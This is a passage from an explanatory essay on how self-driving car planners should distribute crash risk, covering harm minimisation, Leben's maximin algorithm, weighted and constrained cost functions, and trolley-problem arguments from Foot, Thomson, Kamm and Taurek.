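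Designers also have to choose between counting deaths and counting years of life. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) notes that if lost years matter, road crashes are plausibly a greater moral concern than many of the deadliest diseases, because they are the leading cause of death among children and young adults. Suppose the two pedestrians in the example are old and have 12 years left each, while the cyclist has 60 and the passenger 38. The expected loss is then 4.8 years under A, 18 under B and 13.3 under C, so braking (A), which was the worst manoeuvre when designers counted deaths, is now the best.

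*Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* (Goodall, 2014) mentions a survey whose respondents put a lower value on the lives of older pedestrians. Goodall points out that programming a car with those values would break the code of ethics of the main professional body for electrical engineers, which forbids age discrimination. Geisslinger and colleagues do not take age into account.

Goodall also uses a case to ask whose harm should count. A driverless car is stopped in traffic near a pedestrian crossing when a distracted driver approaches from behind at 30 mph. The driverless car could move into the next lane, but the driver might then hit someone on the crossing. A car programmed to minimise total harm would stay and absorb the impact, even if the crash left its passenger quadriplegic. Goodall thinks most people would find this unacceptable, because the passenger's car was not at fault and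 fault is not part of the harm calculation.

A manufacturer could respond by giving its own passengers extra weight, or by putting them first regardless of total harm. Arfini, Spinelli and Chiffi (2022) list Mercedes in *Ethics of Self-driving Cars* among the companies that have said they would protect passengers first. They object that in an emergency such cars would systematically aim at other people, no matter how many were endangered, and that towns might refuse to allow the cars on their streets.

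### The helmet problem

Arfini and colleagues describe a car on a fast road when a beam falls in front of it. The car can hit the beam and kill its passenger, go left and kill a motorcyclist without a helmet, or go right and probably kill a motorcyclist who is wearing one. To minimise harm, the car would have to go right, because the rider in the helmet has some chance of surviving. This policy puts her at a disadvantage for having spent money on her own safety.

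Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and the collision would kill the rider without a helmet with probability 0.60 or the rider wearing a helmet with probability 0.40. To minimise total harm, the car should hit the rider wearing the helmet. Maximin gives the same result because it minimises the highest risk anyone faces, which is 0.40 if the car hits her and 0.60 if it hits the other rider. Protecting the worst-placed person therefore does not solve the problem here.

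Arfini and colleagues add that people might stop wearing helmets to avoid becoming targets. Whether they would depends on how common such emergencies are. Suppose that helmeted riders have 1,000 ordinary crashes in a year and face ten such dilemmas, with the same fatality rates in both. Helmets would save 200 lives in the ordinary crashes, while being targeted would cause four deaths in the dilemmas, so a rider who knew these figures would keep wearing her helmet.

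But aiming at the rider with the helmet saves very few lives. Over ten dilemmas, it saves two compared with always hitting the rider without one. If even 1% of riders stopped wearing helmets in response, the extra deaths in ordinary crashes would cancel the gain. So someone who cares only about total harm has a reason to leave helmets out of the calculation, and someone who cares about fairness has a stronger one. In the dilemmas themselves, though, a car that chooses at random between the two riders kills more people, an average of 0.50 per dilemma compared with 0.40 for a car that aims at the rider with the helmet.

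Leaving out helmets does not remove every version of the problem. Goodall warns that a car minimising total injury may consistently choose to hit an SUV over an ordinary saloon, because the SUV protects its occupants better. The harm model of Geisslinger and colleagues ignores helmets but includes the mass of both vehicles, so people in heavy cars count as harder to hurt.

### Protecting whoever is worst placed

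Total expected harm does not show how the risk is spread between people. Maximin minimises the highest risk that any one person bears, which in the three-way example is 0.20 under A, 0.30 under B and 0.35 under C. Under this rule the car should brake in lane (A), even though this means 0.10 more expected deaths than swerving towards the cyclist.

Derek Leben turned maximin into a collision algorithm in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*. He borrows from the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that fair rules are the ones people would agree to if they did not know what position they would occupy in society. Rawls thought that such people would make the worst position as good as possible. The algorithm, which Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) explains in detail, goes like this:

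1. Estimate each person's probability of survival under each manoeuvre.
2. For each manoeuvre, find the lowest of these probabilities.
3. Choose the manoeuvre whose lowest probability is the highest.
4. If several manoeuvres tie, set their lowest figures aside and compare the next-lowest, and so on. If the tie never breaks, choose at random.

In the three-way example the lowest survival probabilities are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.65, so the car brakes. Step 4 also helps in the version with perfect knowledge, where every manoeuvre is certain to kill somebody and plain maximin cannot rank them. Once the algorithm has set aside one certain death from each manoeuvre, only A still has another, so the car rules out A and chooses at random whether the cyclist or the passenger dies.

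The example in Philosophical Disquisitions is harder to accept. Four pedestrians stumble into the road. If the car brakes, it hits them, and each has a 0.05 chance of surviving. If it swerves into a wall, its passenger has a 0.01 chance of surviving. Anyone the car spares has a 0.99 chance. The algorithm brakes because 0.05 is higher than 0.01, even though braking leads to 3.81 expected deaths and swerving to 1.03.

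If the 0.05 and the 0.01 were swapped, the algorithm would swerve. Whether the car endangers four people or one therefore depends on a difference of four percentage points, which is probably smaller than the error in any planner's estimate.

In *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Keeling rejects the algorithm. One of his arguments relies on continuity, an axiom of standard decision theory. It implies that a clear gain can outweigh a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad. People act on this when they cross a road to buy a coffee despite a very small added risk of death, whereas someone who considered only the worst possible outcome would not cross.

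Leben applies maximin to probabilities of survival, so his car does not freeze in this way, but a small change in probability can still reverse its choice. Suppose that each swerve in the three-way example is certain to kill its one victim, while braking kills each pedestrian with probability 0.99. The car brakes, even though braking has 1.98 expected deaths and swerving has 1. If the probability of 0.99 rises to 1, step 4 makes the car swerve.

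Keeling also sees a difference between Rawls's problem and Leben's. Rawls applied maximin to primary goods, which are things people need whatever they want from life. Survival is such a good, but a probability of survival is not obviously one. Self-interested people who want to live would presumably consider their overall chance of survival. In the four-pedestrian case, someone equally likely to be any of the five people has a 76% chance of dying if the car brakes and a 21% chance if it swerves.

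Rawls could reply that people choosing the rules of a society have no such probabilities. Leben cannot easily give the same reply, because he assumes an equal chance himself when he justifies the tie-break in step 4.

His other replies are more modest. He suggests that people who really did not know who they would be might favour maximin, and that any moral rule gives strange results if a car follows it consistently. The second point is true, but harm minimisation kills fewer people. Another worry is that his algorithm rewards people for being easy to kill, as in the helmet problem. Philosophical Disquisitions answers that such emergencies are too rare to change how people behave, and the figures for the two motorcyclists support this.

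### Mixing the two rules

Many people will want some of each rule. They would accept a slightly higher death toll to avoid putting one person in great danger, but they would not let four people die to spare one a marginally greater risk. A designer can express this with a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

$$\text{cost} = (1-w) \times \text{total} + w \times \text{highest individual risk}$$

When *w* is 0 this is harm minimisation, and when *w* is 1 it is maximin. B and C each endanger one person, so the total for each equals its highest individual risk, and *w* makes no difference. For A, the quantity being minimised falls as *w* rises.

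| Weight *w* | A: brake in lane | B: swerve towards the cyclist | C: swerve into the lorry | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | B |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | B |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | A and B tie |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | A |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | A |

The choice switches from B to A when *w* passes 0.5. At that weight, the policy allows up to 0.1 extra expected deaths to lower the highest individual risk by 0.1. At a weight of 0.75, it allows up to 0.3 for the same reduction.

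*w* cannot be derived from crash tests or traffic records. Researchers could infer a value from the manoeuvres people say they prefer, but that would measure those people's opinions. The meaning of a given *w* also depends on how the designer writes the formula. If the first term is the average risk per person instead of the total, the scores for A and B are 0.10 and 0.075 at *w* = 0, and the preferred manoeuvre changes at *w* = 0.2. An engineer who copied *w* = 0.3 from one planner into another could therefore make a car brake where it would have swerved.

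### A planner with several principles

The main worked-out system of this kind is the planner of Geisslinger and colleagues, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. One of them, Franziska Poszler, explained in a press release on Presseportal that traditional ethical theories had led to a dead end, because in many traffic situations every option violates some principle. The planner gives each principle a term in the cost function and adds the terms up:

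$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

$J_B$, which they call the Bayes term, is the average risk per road user. $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between two road users, so it penalises unequal distributions. $J_M$, their version of maximin, is the worst injury that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. $J_R$ discounts the risk to people who are responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule, but never completely, since the planner would then ignore those people altogether.

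The risks themselves come from a neural network that predicts where others will go, together with a harm model that the researchers fitted to US crash records. The main input to the harm model is how abruptly a collision changes someone's speed. When road users A and B collide, the change for A is

$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B} \times \text{closing speed}$$

where *m* is mass. The closing speed is the speed at which A and B approach each other, and it depends on how fast each is moving and on the angle between their directions. If a 2,000 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with her bicycle, she takes 96% of that speed and the car takes 4%. The model also has separate settings for people without a vehicle around them.

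The terms other than the discount give these scores in the three-way example, if the passenger counts as one of the four road users.

| Term | A: brake in lane | B: swerve towards the cyclist | C: swerve into the lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk ($J_B$) | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.088 |
| Inequality of risk ($J_E$) | 0.133 | 0.150 | 0.175 |
| Worst possible injury ($J_M$) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum with equal weights | 1.233 | 1.225 | 1.263 |

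With equal weights, B scores best by a small margin. The worst-injury term doesn't affect the result because every manoeuvre could kill someone. But the pedestrians stepped out against the signal, and if the planner discounts their risk by just over 8%, A scores better than B. Whoever sets the discount is therefore choosing between the pedestrians and the cyclist.

The equality term has a defect familiar from philosophical debates about levelling down. Under B, the cyclist bears all the risk. Suppose the car could take another path that was just as dangerous for her and also put the other three people in slight danger. The risks would be more equal, but nobody would be better off. If the equality weight is more than one and a half times the Bayes weight, the formula gives this path a better score than B. The published tests used equal weights, which avoid the problem in this example.

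Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and some written to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only its own car's risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero under all three, so they looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical and selfish planners exposed their own car to similar risks, but the ethical planner posed much lower risks to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

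The simulated crashes match this pattern less closely, since pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much harm under the ethical planner as under the selfish one. The researchers attributed this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. They left the responsibility discount out of the tests because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car.

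The equal weights were only an example. Geisslinger and colleagues think that society should choose the actual weights, and that these may differ between countries. A weighted sum avoids Poszler's dead end because it always returns an answer, but the conflict between principles becomes a disagreement about the weights.

### What planners have done since

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, took over the risk measure of Geisslinger and colleagues and used it to train a network by reinforcement learning. Their system, EthicAR, does not add ethical risk to the other goals with a fixed weight. It looks for the policy π with the highest driving reward *J* among those whose accumulated ethical risk *D* stays below a limit *η*:

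$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\pi) \le \eta$$

During training, the software raises the penalty on risk when the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when the policy is below the limit. Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so the network also trains on them more often than on ordinary ones. In tests on real traffic data, EthicAR had a lower ethical risk than the systems that Li and Okhrin compared it with, and it still drove well. Engineers now have to pick the limit, *η*, instead of the penalty, and a looser limit lets the car make more progress but puts other people in more danger.

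Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, criticise the earlier planner for estimating every risk from the driverless car's point of view. Suppose a driverless car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in. The driverless car has tracked the other vehicle throughout and calculates a low risk, but the other driver does not know it is coming. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore calculate two risks for each pair of vehicles, one from each vehicle's point of view, and compare three cost functions. The egoistic one uses only the risk to the driverless car, the altruistic one uses only the risk to others, and the collective one averages the two.

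In 683 simulated scenarios, mostly at T-junctions, the collective planner raised the risk to its own car by 7.5% to 8.7% compared with the egoistic planner, but lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic planner had the worst overall result because it put its own car in so much danger.

The collective cost is a form of harm minimisation that counts vehicles instead of people, so a full minibus has the same weight as a car with one occupant. In the three-way example, it leads to B. The altruistic cost leads to C, which endangers nobody outside the car. Under the egoistic cost, A and B tie for best because the passenger is safe in both.

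Considering what other drivers can predict is an advance. The car merged into a narrow gap when the simulated drivers had a good idea of where it was going, and otherwise slowed down and took a wider one. But Tolksdorf and colleagues set the drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models that estimate it are still at an early stage. They also measured success by the same kind of risk that the planner was minimising, so the percentages cannot show how many injuries the planner would prevent on a road.

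### The same weights in ordinary traffic

A planner uses its cost function on every journey, and most of the risks it distributes are tiny. Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. If it passes close to her, her risk of death is 4 in a million and the passenger's is 1 in a million. If it moves further out, her risk falls to 3 in a million, but the passenger's rises to 3 in a million because the oncoming cars are closer. (The figures are invented and leave out the people in the oncoming cars.) The close pass has the lower total risk, 5 in a million against 6, but the wide pass has the lower maximum individual risk, 3 in a million against 4. Under the mixed rule, the car changes from the close pass to the wide one when *w* passes 0.5, the same value at which it changes from B to A in the emergency.

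The car could also stay behind the cyclist. Geisslinger and colleagues use this case to illustrate their planner's preset maximum risk. If overtaking would exceed the limit, the car waits. They give no value for the limit, because it depends on how much risk a society will accept in exchange for mobility.

Choosing a speed beside parked cars raises the same question. A driverless car doing 50 km/h cannot stop in time for a person who appears 10 metres ahead. At 30 km/h it can stop in about 6 metres, but it takes 60 seconds instead of 36 to drive down a 500-metre street.

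| Speed | Time to cover 500 m | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 36 s | 14.8 m |
| 40 km/h | 45 s | 9.9 m |
| 30 km/h | 60 s | 6.0 m |
| 20 km/h | 90 s | 3.0 m |

Slowing to 40 km/h adds only nine seconds and is just enough to save the person at 10 metres. Slowing to 30 km/h adds another fifteen seconds and helps people who appear between 6 and 10 metres ahead. At 20 km/h the car could stop for someone 4 metres away, but the journey would take two and a half times as long as at 50 km/h. The table doesn't show which speed is right. The Rees Jeffreys Road Fund reports broad support in workshops and surveys for the principle that self-driving vehicles should not take risks to save time, but any car that drives down this street faster than walking pace is taking such a risk.

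Governments already assign money values to both lives and travel time when they plan roads. In 2015 the US Department of Transportation recommended valuing a prevented death at $9.4 million and an hour of a traveller's time at $13.30. At those values, the 24 seconds that one passenger loses by travelling at 30 km/h instead of 50 are worth about 9 cents, so slowing down is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a death by at least 1 in 106 million. If the passenger's time is worth ten times as much, the threshold rises to about 1 in 11 million. Crash data can help to estimate how much the lower speed reduces the risk on a particular street. How much an hour is worth is a value judgement, and a difficult one here, because the passenger gains the time while the person behind the parked car bears most of the risk.

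## Setting limits on harming some people to save others

Under some combinations of risks, harm minimisation, maximin and mixtures of the two can each require a car to steer at a cyclist who has done nothing wrong. Many people think she has a right not to be treated this way, even if steering at her would reduce the total harm. A rights-based constraint includes that right in the driving policy. The arguments for such constraints go back to a few short papers about trams, judges and surgeons, which give less support to a ban on swerving than people often assume.

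### The tram driver and the judge

*The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) compares two people who can each save five lives, but only if one other person dies. The driver of a runaway tram can steer from a track where five men are working onto a track with one. A judge can stop a mob from killing five hostages, but only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Most people think the driver should switch tracks but are appalled at the idea of the judge framing the man.

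The doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral thought, offers an explanation. It holds that people may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even though they may not aim at that harm as an end or a means. The driver doesn't need the man on the track to die. If the man found a foothold in the tunnel wall and survived, the driver would not then try to kill him. The judge, however, needs a death, so if the hanging failed he would have to find another way to kill the man.

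Double effect therefore does not rule out manoeuvre B in the three-way example, because the car swerves to miss the pedestrians and would still miss them if the cyclist were not there. The doctrine would rule out hitting her to slow the car down.

*On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants* (2014) asks whether attacking someone differs in itself from harming her as a side effect, or only because an attack is much more likely to kill. A planner already takes probabilities into account, so if they are the whole difference, double effect, the principle that intended harm is harder to justify than a side effect, adds nothing to the cost function. Foot saw that intention and probability could be confused and set probabilities aside, but she still rejected double effect as the explanation.

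Her own explanation distinguishes negative duties, which are duties not to injure people, from positive duties, which are duties to help them. Negative duties are generally stricter. The judge would break a negative duty to fulfil a positive one. The driver kills somebody whichever track he takes, so he has only negative duties to weigh against each other, and should do the least injury he can.

If a car's designer is like the tram driver, the reasoning in the classic paper on negative duties supports minimising harm, which here means choosing B. Every manoeuvre in the example endangers someone through the company's own car, and B has the fewest expected deaths, at 0.30. Anyone who wants to protect the cyclist needs a further principle, or a reason to think the designer's position differs from the driver's.

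### The bystander at the switch

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, pointed out that the bystander in Switch, unlike the driver, merely lets the five die if he does nothing. Foot's duties seem to imply that he must leave the switch alone. Thomson thought that he may throw it, and proposed two conditions that make this permissible:

- **Redirection:** he saves the five by making the thing that already threatens them threaten one person instead.
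- **Innocent means:** the steps he takes to redirect it do not themselves infringe a serious right of that person.

Pushing the man in the Bridge case fails the test of innocent means because the push would infringe his rights even if he landed unhurt. By contrast, turning a trolley onto someone's track would not wrong him if the trolley missed him.

Manoeuvre B is a redirection, because the car that threatens the pedestrians would threaten the cyclist instead. It is less clear whether the means are innocent. A track workman has no special right to an empty track, but a cyclist riding lawfully has a right of way, and a car that cuts across her path infringes it even if it misses her. Thomson considers a bystander who has to trespass on the one man's land to reach the switch, and somewhat reluctantly accepts that he may infringe such a minor right. A right of way surely matters more than that,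 since its purpose is to keep people alive.

Even a permissible rescue can wrong the person it harms. Thomson points out that the bystander sacrifices the life of the man on the side track without his consent. Likewise, a manufacturer might act permissibly in programming B and still owe the cyclist's family compensation.

In *Enter Technico*, Hölzer (2025) discusses a version of the bridge case that the philosophers Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair invented for driverless cars. An empty driverless car with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians. The only way to stop it is to send a microcar carrying one passenger into its path.

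The condition about innocent means explains why it would be wrong to stop the runaway car with the passenger's microcar better than the claim that doing so uses him. Driving someone into danger against his will wrongs him in much the same way as pushing him off a bridge. One test for using someone, which Thomson considers and finds too simple, is whether the rescue would still work if he vanished beforehand. An engineer could run this test by deleting the passenger from a simulation. An empty microcar would stop the runaway car almost as well, so by this test nobody uses the passenger.

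### A change of mind about the switch

In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson decided that the bystander may not throw the switch after all. *Thomson's Trolley Switch* (Shaver, 2011) sets out her argument and criticises it. Thomson supposes that the bystander can also turn the trolley onto himself. Morality does not require him to die for the five, but if he refuses to, he can hardly make somebody else die for them. The same applies to a bystander who lacks this third option but would have refused it. A bystander who would have accepted it still lacks the other man's consent, and he may do nothing instead.

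The three-way example has the same structure for the passenger. A leaves the danger with the pedestrians, B moves it to the cyclist, and C moves it to the passenger. On Thomson's later view, a passenger who would refuse C should not ask for B.

Shaver replies that this criticises someone's character but does not settle what he may do. A man who is too selfish to accept a blackened toenail to save five lives still ought to blacken somebody else's toenail if that would save them. He could also hand the decision to a person with better motives. The reply is convincing, and it applies even more clearly to a designer, who is not in the car and risks nothing under any of the three manoeuvres.

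Thomson's later objection to redirecting harm applies only to bystanders. As Shaver notes, she still held that a driver must turn towards the one person, even if he would not have sacrificed himself. Hölzer treats her change of mind as a precedent for no longer regarding redirection as an option for cars, but Thomson's later view rules out programmed swerves only if the designer is a bystander.

### Which of them the designer resembles

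*The New Trolley Problem* observes that Thomson's bystander is better known than Foot's driver. This has probably misled people debating driverless cars, because a bystander has nothing to do with the danger until he touches the switch, while a manufacturer put the dangerous car on the road.

The philosopher Frances Kamm (2024) compares the questions in trolley cases to a detective's questions about who did it and how. *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, published by Justice Everywhere, adapts a case from her work that shows why "who" is difficult for cars. A trolley driver is taking an injured passenger to hospital when he finds someone trapped on the track. If he stops, the passenger will die, but he must stop anyway, because driving on would be killing one person to save another. In the driverless version, the passenger is in a car on a narrow road with a trapped pedestrian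 ahead. The passenger isn't steering and the programmer may be asleep at the time, so it is harder to say who would be killing the pedestrian if the car drove on.

The car should still stop. The company sent a heavy machine down the road and designed how it would respond, so if the machine runs someone over, the company, like a driver, has done more than fail to rescue him.

As for "how", Kamm's own theory distinguishes harm caused by the rescue itself from harm caused by a mere means to it. Turning a trolley away from five people is itself their rescue, and the harm to the one person follows from that. Swerving away from the pedestrians is likewise their rescue, so her theory, like Thomson's early one, does not rule out B.

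The designer also differs from both characters. The driver makes one choice about particular people, while the designer writes a policy for thousands of emergencies. The designer also affects how many emergencies there will be by setting the car's speed. Thomson describes a surgeon whose careless prescribing has destroyed the organs of five patients. If they die, he will have killed them, but he still may not cut up a healthy visitor to save them. A manufacturer whose car was going too fast is partly in the surgeon's position. It has a reason to make the car drive more slowly in future because it is responsible for the danger, but that responsibility gives it no extra right to use the cyclist.

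Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, states the remaining puzzle of how someone could accept turning the trolley and still hold that cars should not swerve. One possible answer is that roads, unlike trolley tracks in thought experiments, have rules that people rely on when they decide where to ride and walk.

### Whether the number of lives matters

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek argued against deciding whom to save by counting lives. In his main example, which Pomona College's *Do Numbers Count?* (2019) summarises, one person needs a whole dose of a drug to live and five others each need a fifth of it. Taurek denied that anyone must save the five, because each of the six stands to lose one life and nobody suffers five deaths. He was inclined to toss a coin, which gives everyone the same chance.

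A car could do something similar. If each manoeuvre in the three-way example is certain to kill, choosing at random between A, B and C gives all four people a one-in-three chance of death, but raises the average number of deaths from 1 to 1.33. With the original estimates, the car could brake about 45% of the time, swerve towards the cyclist about 30% of the time, and otherwise swerve into the lorry. Before the draw, everyone's risk would be about 0.09, less than half the 0.20 that each pedestrian faces if the car always brakes. The expected deaths would be 0.36, compared with 0.40 for always braking and 0.30 for always swerving towards the cyclist.

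A lottery is a serious option for people who care about spreading risk. But other road users could not predict what the car would do, and it would still sometimes steer at the cyclist. Someone who thinks this violates the cyclist's rights will still object if the computer chose at random.

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, identified a weak step in Taurek's argument. Taurek says that a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, and that outsiders ought to do whatever the man ought to do, which would imply that outsiders need not save the life either. The obvious reply is that people may give their own bodies a priority that outsiders need not give them. A car's designer is an outsider, so the passenger's permission to favour himself does not automatically pass to the company, although selling him a ride may create other duties.

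The German Federal Constitutional Court rejected a different appeal to numbers. A law of 2005 allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner if the hijackers meant to use it as a weapon. On 15 February 2006 the court struck the law down. It held that the state would be treating innocent passengers and crew as mere objects in an operation to save others, which violates their dignity and their right to life. The fact that they would probably die minutes later anyway made no difference. The court saw no such objection to shooting down a plane with only the attackers on board, because they were responsible for the danger. (It voided the whole provision, for a separate reason about the federal parliament's powers.)

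The ruling does not settle what a car may do, because it concerned a state order to kill particular people with near certainty. A driving policy distributes smaller risks among people who can't be identified in advance. The air force would also have fired at the passengers' plane, whereas a swerving car does not aim at the cyclist. Still, the court distinguished people who create a danger from those who do not, and Germany's ethics commission for automated driving later adopted a similar distinction.

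### Protecting people who were not part of the danger

One constraint is that a car should not move danger onto someone who was not part of it. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* draws on Foot and Thomson to make a similar distinction between involved and uninvolved people, and argues that this is better than harm minimisation alone, both ethically and in practice.

In the three-way example, the constraint rules out B, as a similar ban did when the outcomes were certain. Of the remaining options, C has the lowest expected harm. If the constraint also protects passengers, it rules out C too, leaving only A.

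| Whom the constraint protects | Manoeuvres left | Choice | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A, B, C | B | 0.30 |
| The cyclist | A, C | C | 0.35 |
| The cyclist and the passenger | A | A | 0.40 |

Protecting the cyclist adds 0.05 expected deaths, and protecting the passenger too adds another 0.05. People who favour the constraint should accept this openly instead of claiming it also saves the most lives.

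The pedestrians are part of the danger because they stepped out against the signal, so the car may not rescue them by endangering someone else. It must still brake as hard for them as for anyone else, and the rule doesn't imply that they deserve to die. Even so, the rule can be harsh, because a five-year-old who runs after a ball has created the danger without being to blame, and an adult may have stepped out because someone pushed her. Limiting the rule to people who are to blame would require the software to judge why they stepped out in a fraction of a second, but applying it to everyone who causes the danger would treat the child like a reckless adult.

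The passenger is harder to classify. He did nothing wrong and controls nothing, but he chose to travel in the car that endangers everyone else, and he benefits from the journey. This is a fair reason to ask more of him than of the cyclist. This reason is weaker for a child whose parents put her in the car, or for a blind man with no other way to get to work.

Sometimes nobody causes the danger. If a landslide blocks the road, the people in the car's path are involved only because of where they are. The constraint then needs a baseline course against which to judge whether the car has moved the danger. "Stay in lane and brake" is the natural choice, but it is ambiguous when the car is halfway through a lane change. If the baseline is to finish the change, a cyclist in the new lane was already in danger, but if it is to return to the old lane, hitting her counts as moving the danger onto her.

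### Putting a constraint into a planner

Engineers can enforce a constraint with a hard limit, much like the preset maximum risk in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner. If the limit on any uninvolved person's risk of death is 0.10, the planner rules out B and chooses the best-scoring option that remains.

A strict priority order, unlike a hard limit, always returns an answer. The planner ranks manoeuvres by the most important concern and considers the next one only to break ties. As a result, a tiny difference in a higher concern outweighs an enormous difference in a lower one. If B gave the cyclist only a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, a planner that put risk to uninvolved people first, and counted the passenger as involved, would still choose C and give the passenger a risk of 0.35.

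With a large penalty, everything stays in one sum:

$$\text{cost} = \text{total expected harm} + K \times \text{risk to uninvolved people}$$

In the three-way example, any *K* above one sixth gives C a lower total than B. With *K* = 10, B's total is 0.30 + 3.00 = 3.30. But if the lorry were not there and 17 pedestrians were in the road, each with a 0.20 risk, the total for braking would be 3.40, so the car would swerve at the cyclist. Some philosophers would welcome this result because they think rights give way when enough lives are at stake. Anyone who thinks rights never give way should not use a penalty.

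Penalising a manoeuvre during training only makes a learned planner less likely to choose it, and the planner may still do so in a new situation. A separate layer that checks each trajectory can apply a hard limit more reliably, provided the perception software can tell who is uninvolved. In the example, the software would have to detect the colour of the pedestrian signal as well as the pedestrians.

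### Duties that drivers already have

Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford, thinks traffic law already settles most of these cases. He told Stanford HAI that his work with colleagues at Ford drew on the traffic code, appeal court decisions and jury instructions. Drivers owe other road users a duty of care, which means following the code except where breaking it is necessary to avoid a collision. For instance, a car may cross a double yellow line to avoid a bicycle if nothing is coming the other way.

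If a driverless car meets this duty to everyone, a collision can happen only because of somebody else's breach or something like a mechanical failure or a falling tree. When a person is at fault, the car should do everything it physically can to avoid hitting them, "without dragging anybody else into it". In the three-way example, the car would brake in lane without comparing 0.40 with 0.30.

This rule is attractive because people who obey the law know that a driverless car will not deliberately redirect danger toward them in an emergency, and the car will still do its best to protect people who break the law. Gerdes also warns that a manufacturer that programmed a car to kill one person to save five would probably face significant liability.

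The rule is less helpful when two people break their duties at once, such as when a pedestrian steps out from the left while a cyclist runs a red light on the right. It also does not remove the need for estimates. Gerdes calls an instant calculation of everyone's harm practically impossible, but his own car has to estimate whether crossing the yellow line would endanger anyone. If there is a 1% chance that a motorcyclist is hidden round the bend, the duty of care does not by itself determine whether that risk is too high.

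Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote as a doctoral student, also concludes that cars should brake by default. His main reason is uncertainty. A car that leaves its lane may meet people it has not detected, and a car that leaves the road may roll over. This argument will weaken as sensors and prediction improve, whereas Gerdes's argument would apply even if a car could predict every outcome exactly.

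### Constraints when nothing is certain

All driving puts uninvolved people at some risk, so an absolute ban on imposing risk would stop the car from driving at all. A workable constraint has to allow small risks, and the obvious way to do that is to set a threshold.

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith found a problem with thresholds in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Suppose the limit is 0.10, and a car can perform two independent acts, each with a 0.06 chance of killing a different uninvolved person. Each act is within the limit. The chance that at least one person dies is

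$$1 - (1 - 0.06)^2 = 0.1164$$

which is above it. A car that follows the rule one act at a time will therefore do something that the rule forbids when applied to both acts together. Fleets make the problem worse. If overtaking a cyclist carries a 4 in a million risk of killing her, one pass is well within any sensible limit, but over 250,000 passes the chance of at least one death is about 63%.

A defender of the rule can reply that being allowed to do either of two things often does not mean being allowed to do both. A guest may take either of the last two slices of cake, but not both. This reply works if each act is merely allowed. But if the car ought to do each act because each would save several lives, the rule requires two acts that the car is not allowed to do together.

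Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch gave a better reply in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008). Constraints exist to protect the rights of individuals, so a limit should apply to the risk each person faces. In the example, neither person's risk exceeds 0.06, and nobody can complain about the combined risk of 0.1164 because neither person faces it alone. But if both acts endanger the same person, her risk is 0.1164, and the designer has to decide whether to add up risks over a minute, a journey or a year. A yearly limit would also have to cover other companies' cars.

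Choosing a limit of 0.10 over 0.09 is arbitrary, as is the exact number on a speed limit sign, but this isn't a serious objection as long as small changes in the limit rarely change what the car does. Replacing the limit with a penalty proportional to risk avoids the abrupt change at the limit, but it also lets a large enough benefit outweigh anybody's rights.

### Agreeing to the risk in advance

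Another response is that people accept the risks of policies that make everyone safer, including those whom such a policy eventually kills. This is compatible with Taurek's doubts about whether the number of people saved should matter. According to Pomona College, he discussed political institutions separately from individual choices. He allowed that people who share a rescue service could agree beforehand to save the larger group, because this gives each of them the best chance of being saved.

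The argument works well for ordinary driving because most people put others at small risk by travelling, accept similar risks in return, and benefit from the arrangement. It has the same problem as Harsanyi's argument when applied to programmed swerves, because people know roughly which position they will be in. If allowing B cut pedestrians' yearly risk of death from 50 to 40 in a million but raised cyclists' risk from 50 to 52, a committed cyclist would have no reason to agree.

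Even if a policy lowered everyone's risk and so gave them a reason to agree to it, that would not mean they had agreed. Thomson considered the idea that track workmen accept the danger when they take the job, but replied that nobody asks them to consent to having a trolley turned on them. She added that the six people on the tracks might have been children, or people whom someone had pushed out of helicopters. The German court likewise rejected the idea that people who board a plane consent to being shot down, calling it an unrealistic fiction.

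The argument that a policy is acceptable because it lowers everyone's risk could also justify policies that most people would reject. In *The Survival Lottery* (1975), John Harris imagined a scheme that picks healthy people at random and gives their organs to patients who would otherwise die. If one donor saves several people, the scheme could lower everyone's risk of early death, yet most people would refuse to live under it. Lowering everyone's risk is a good reason to allow a policy that spreads small accidental dangers, but a much weaker reason to allow a car to steer at a particular person.

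### The empty car at the red light

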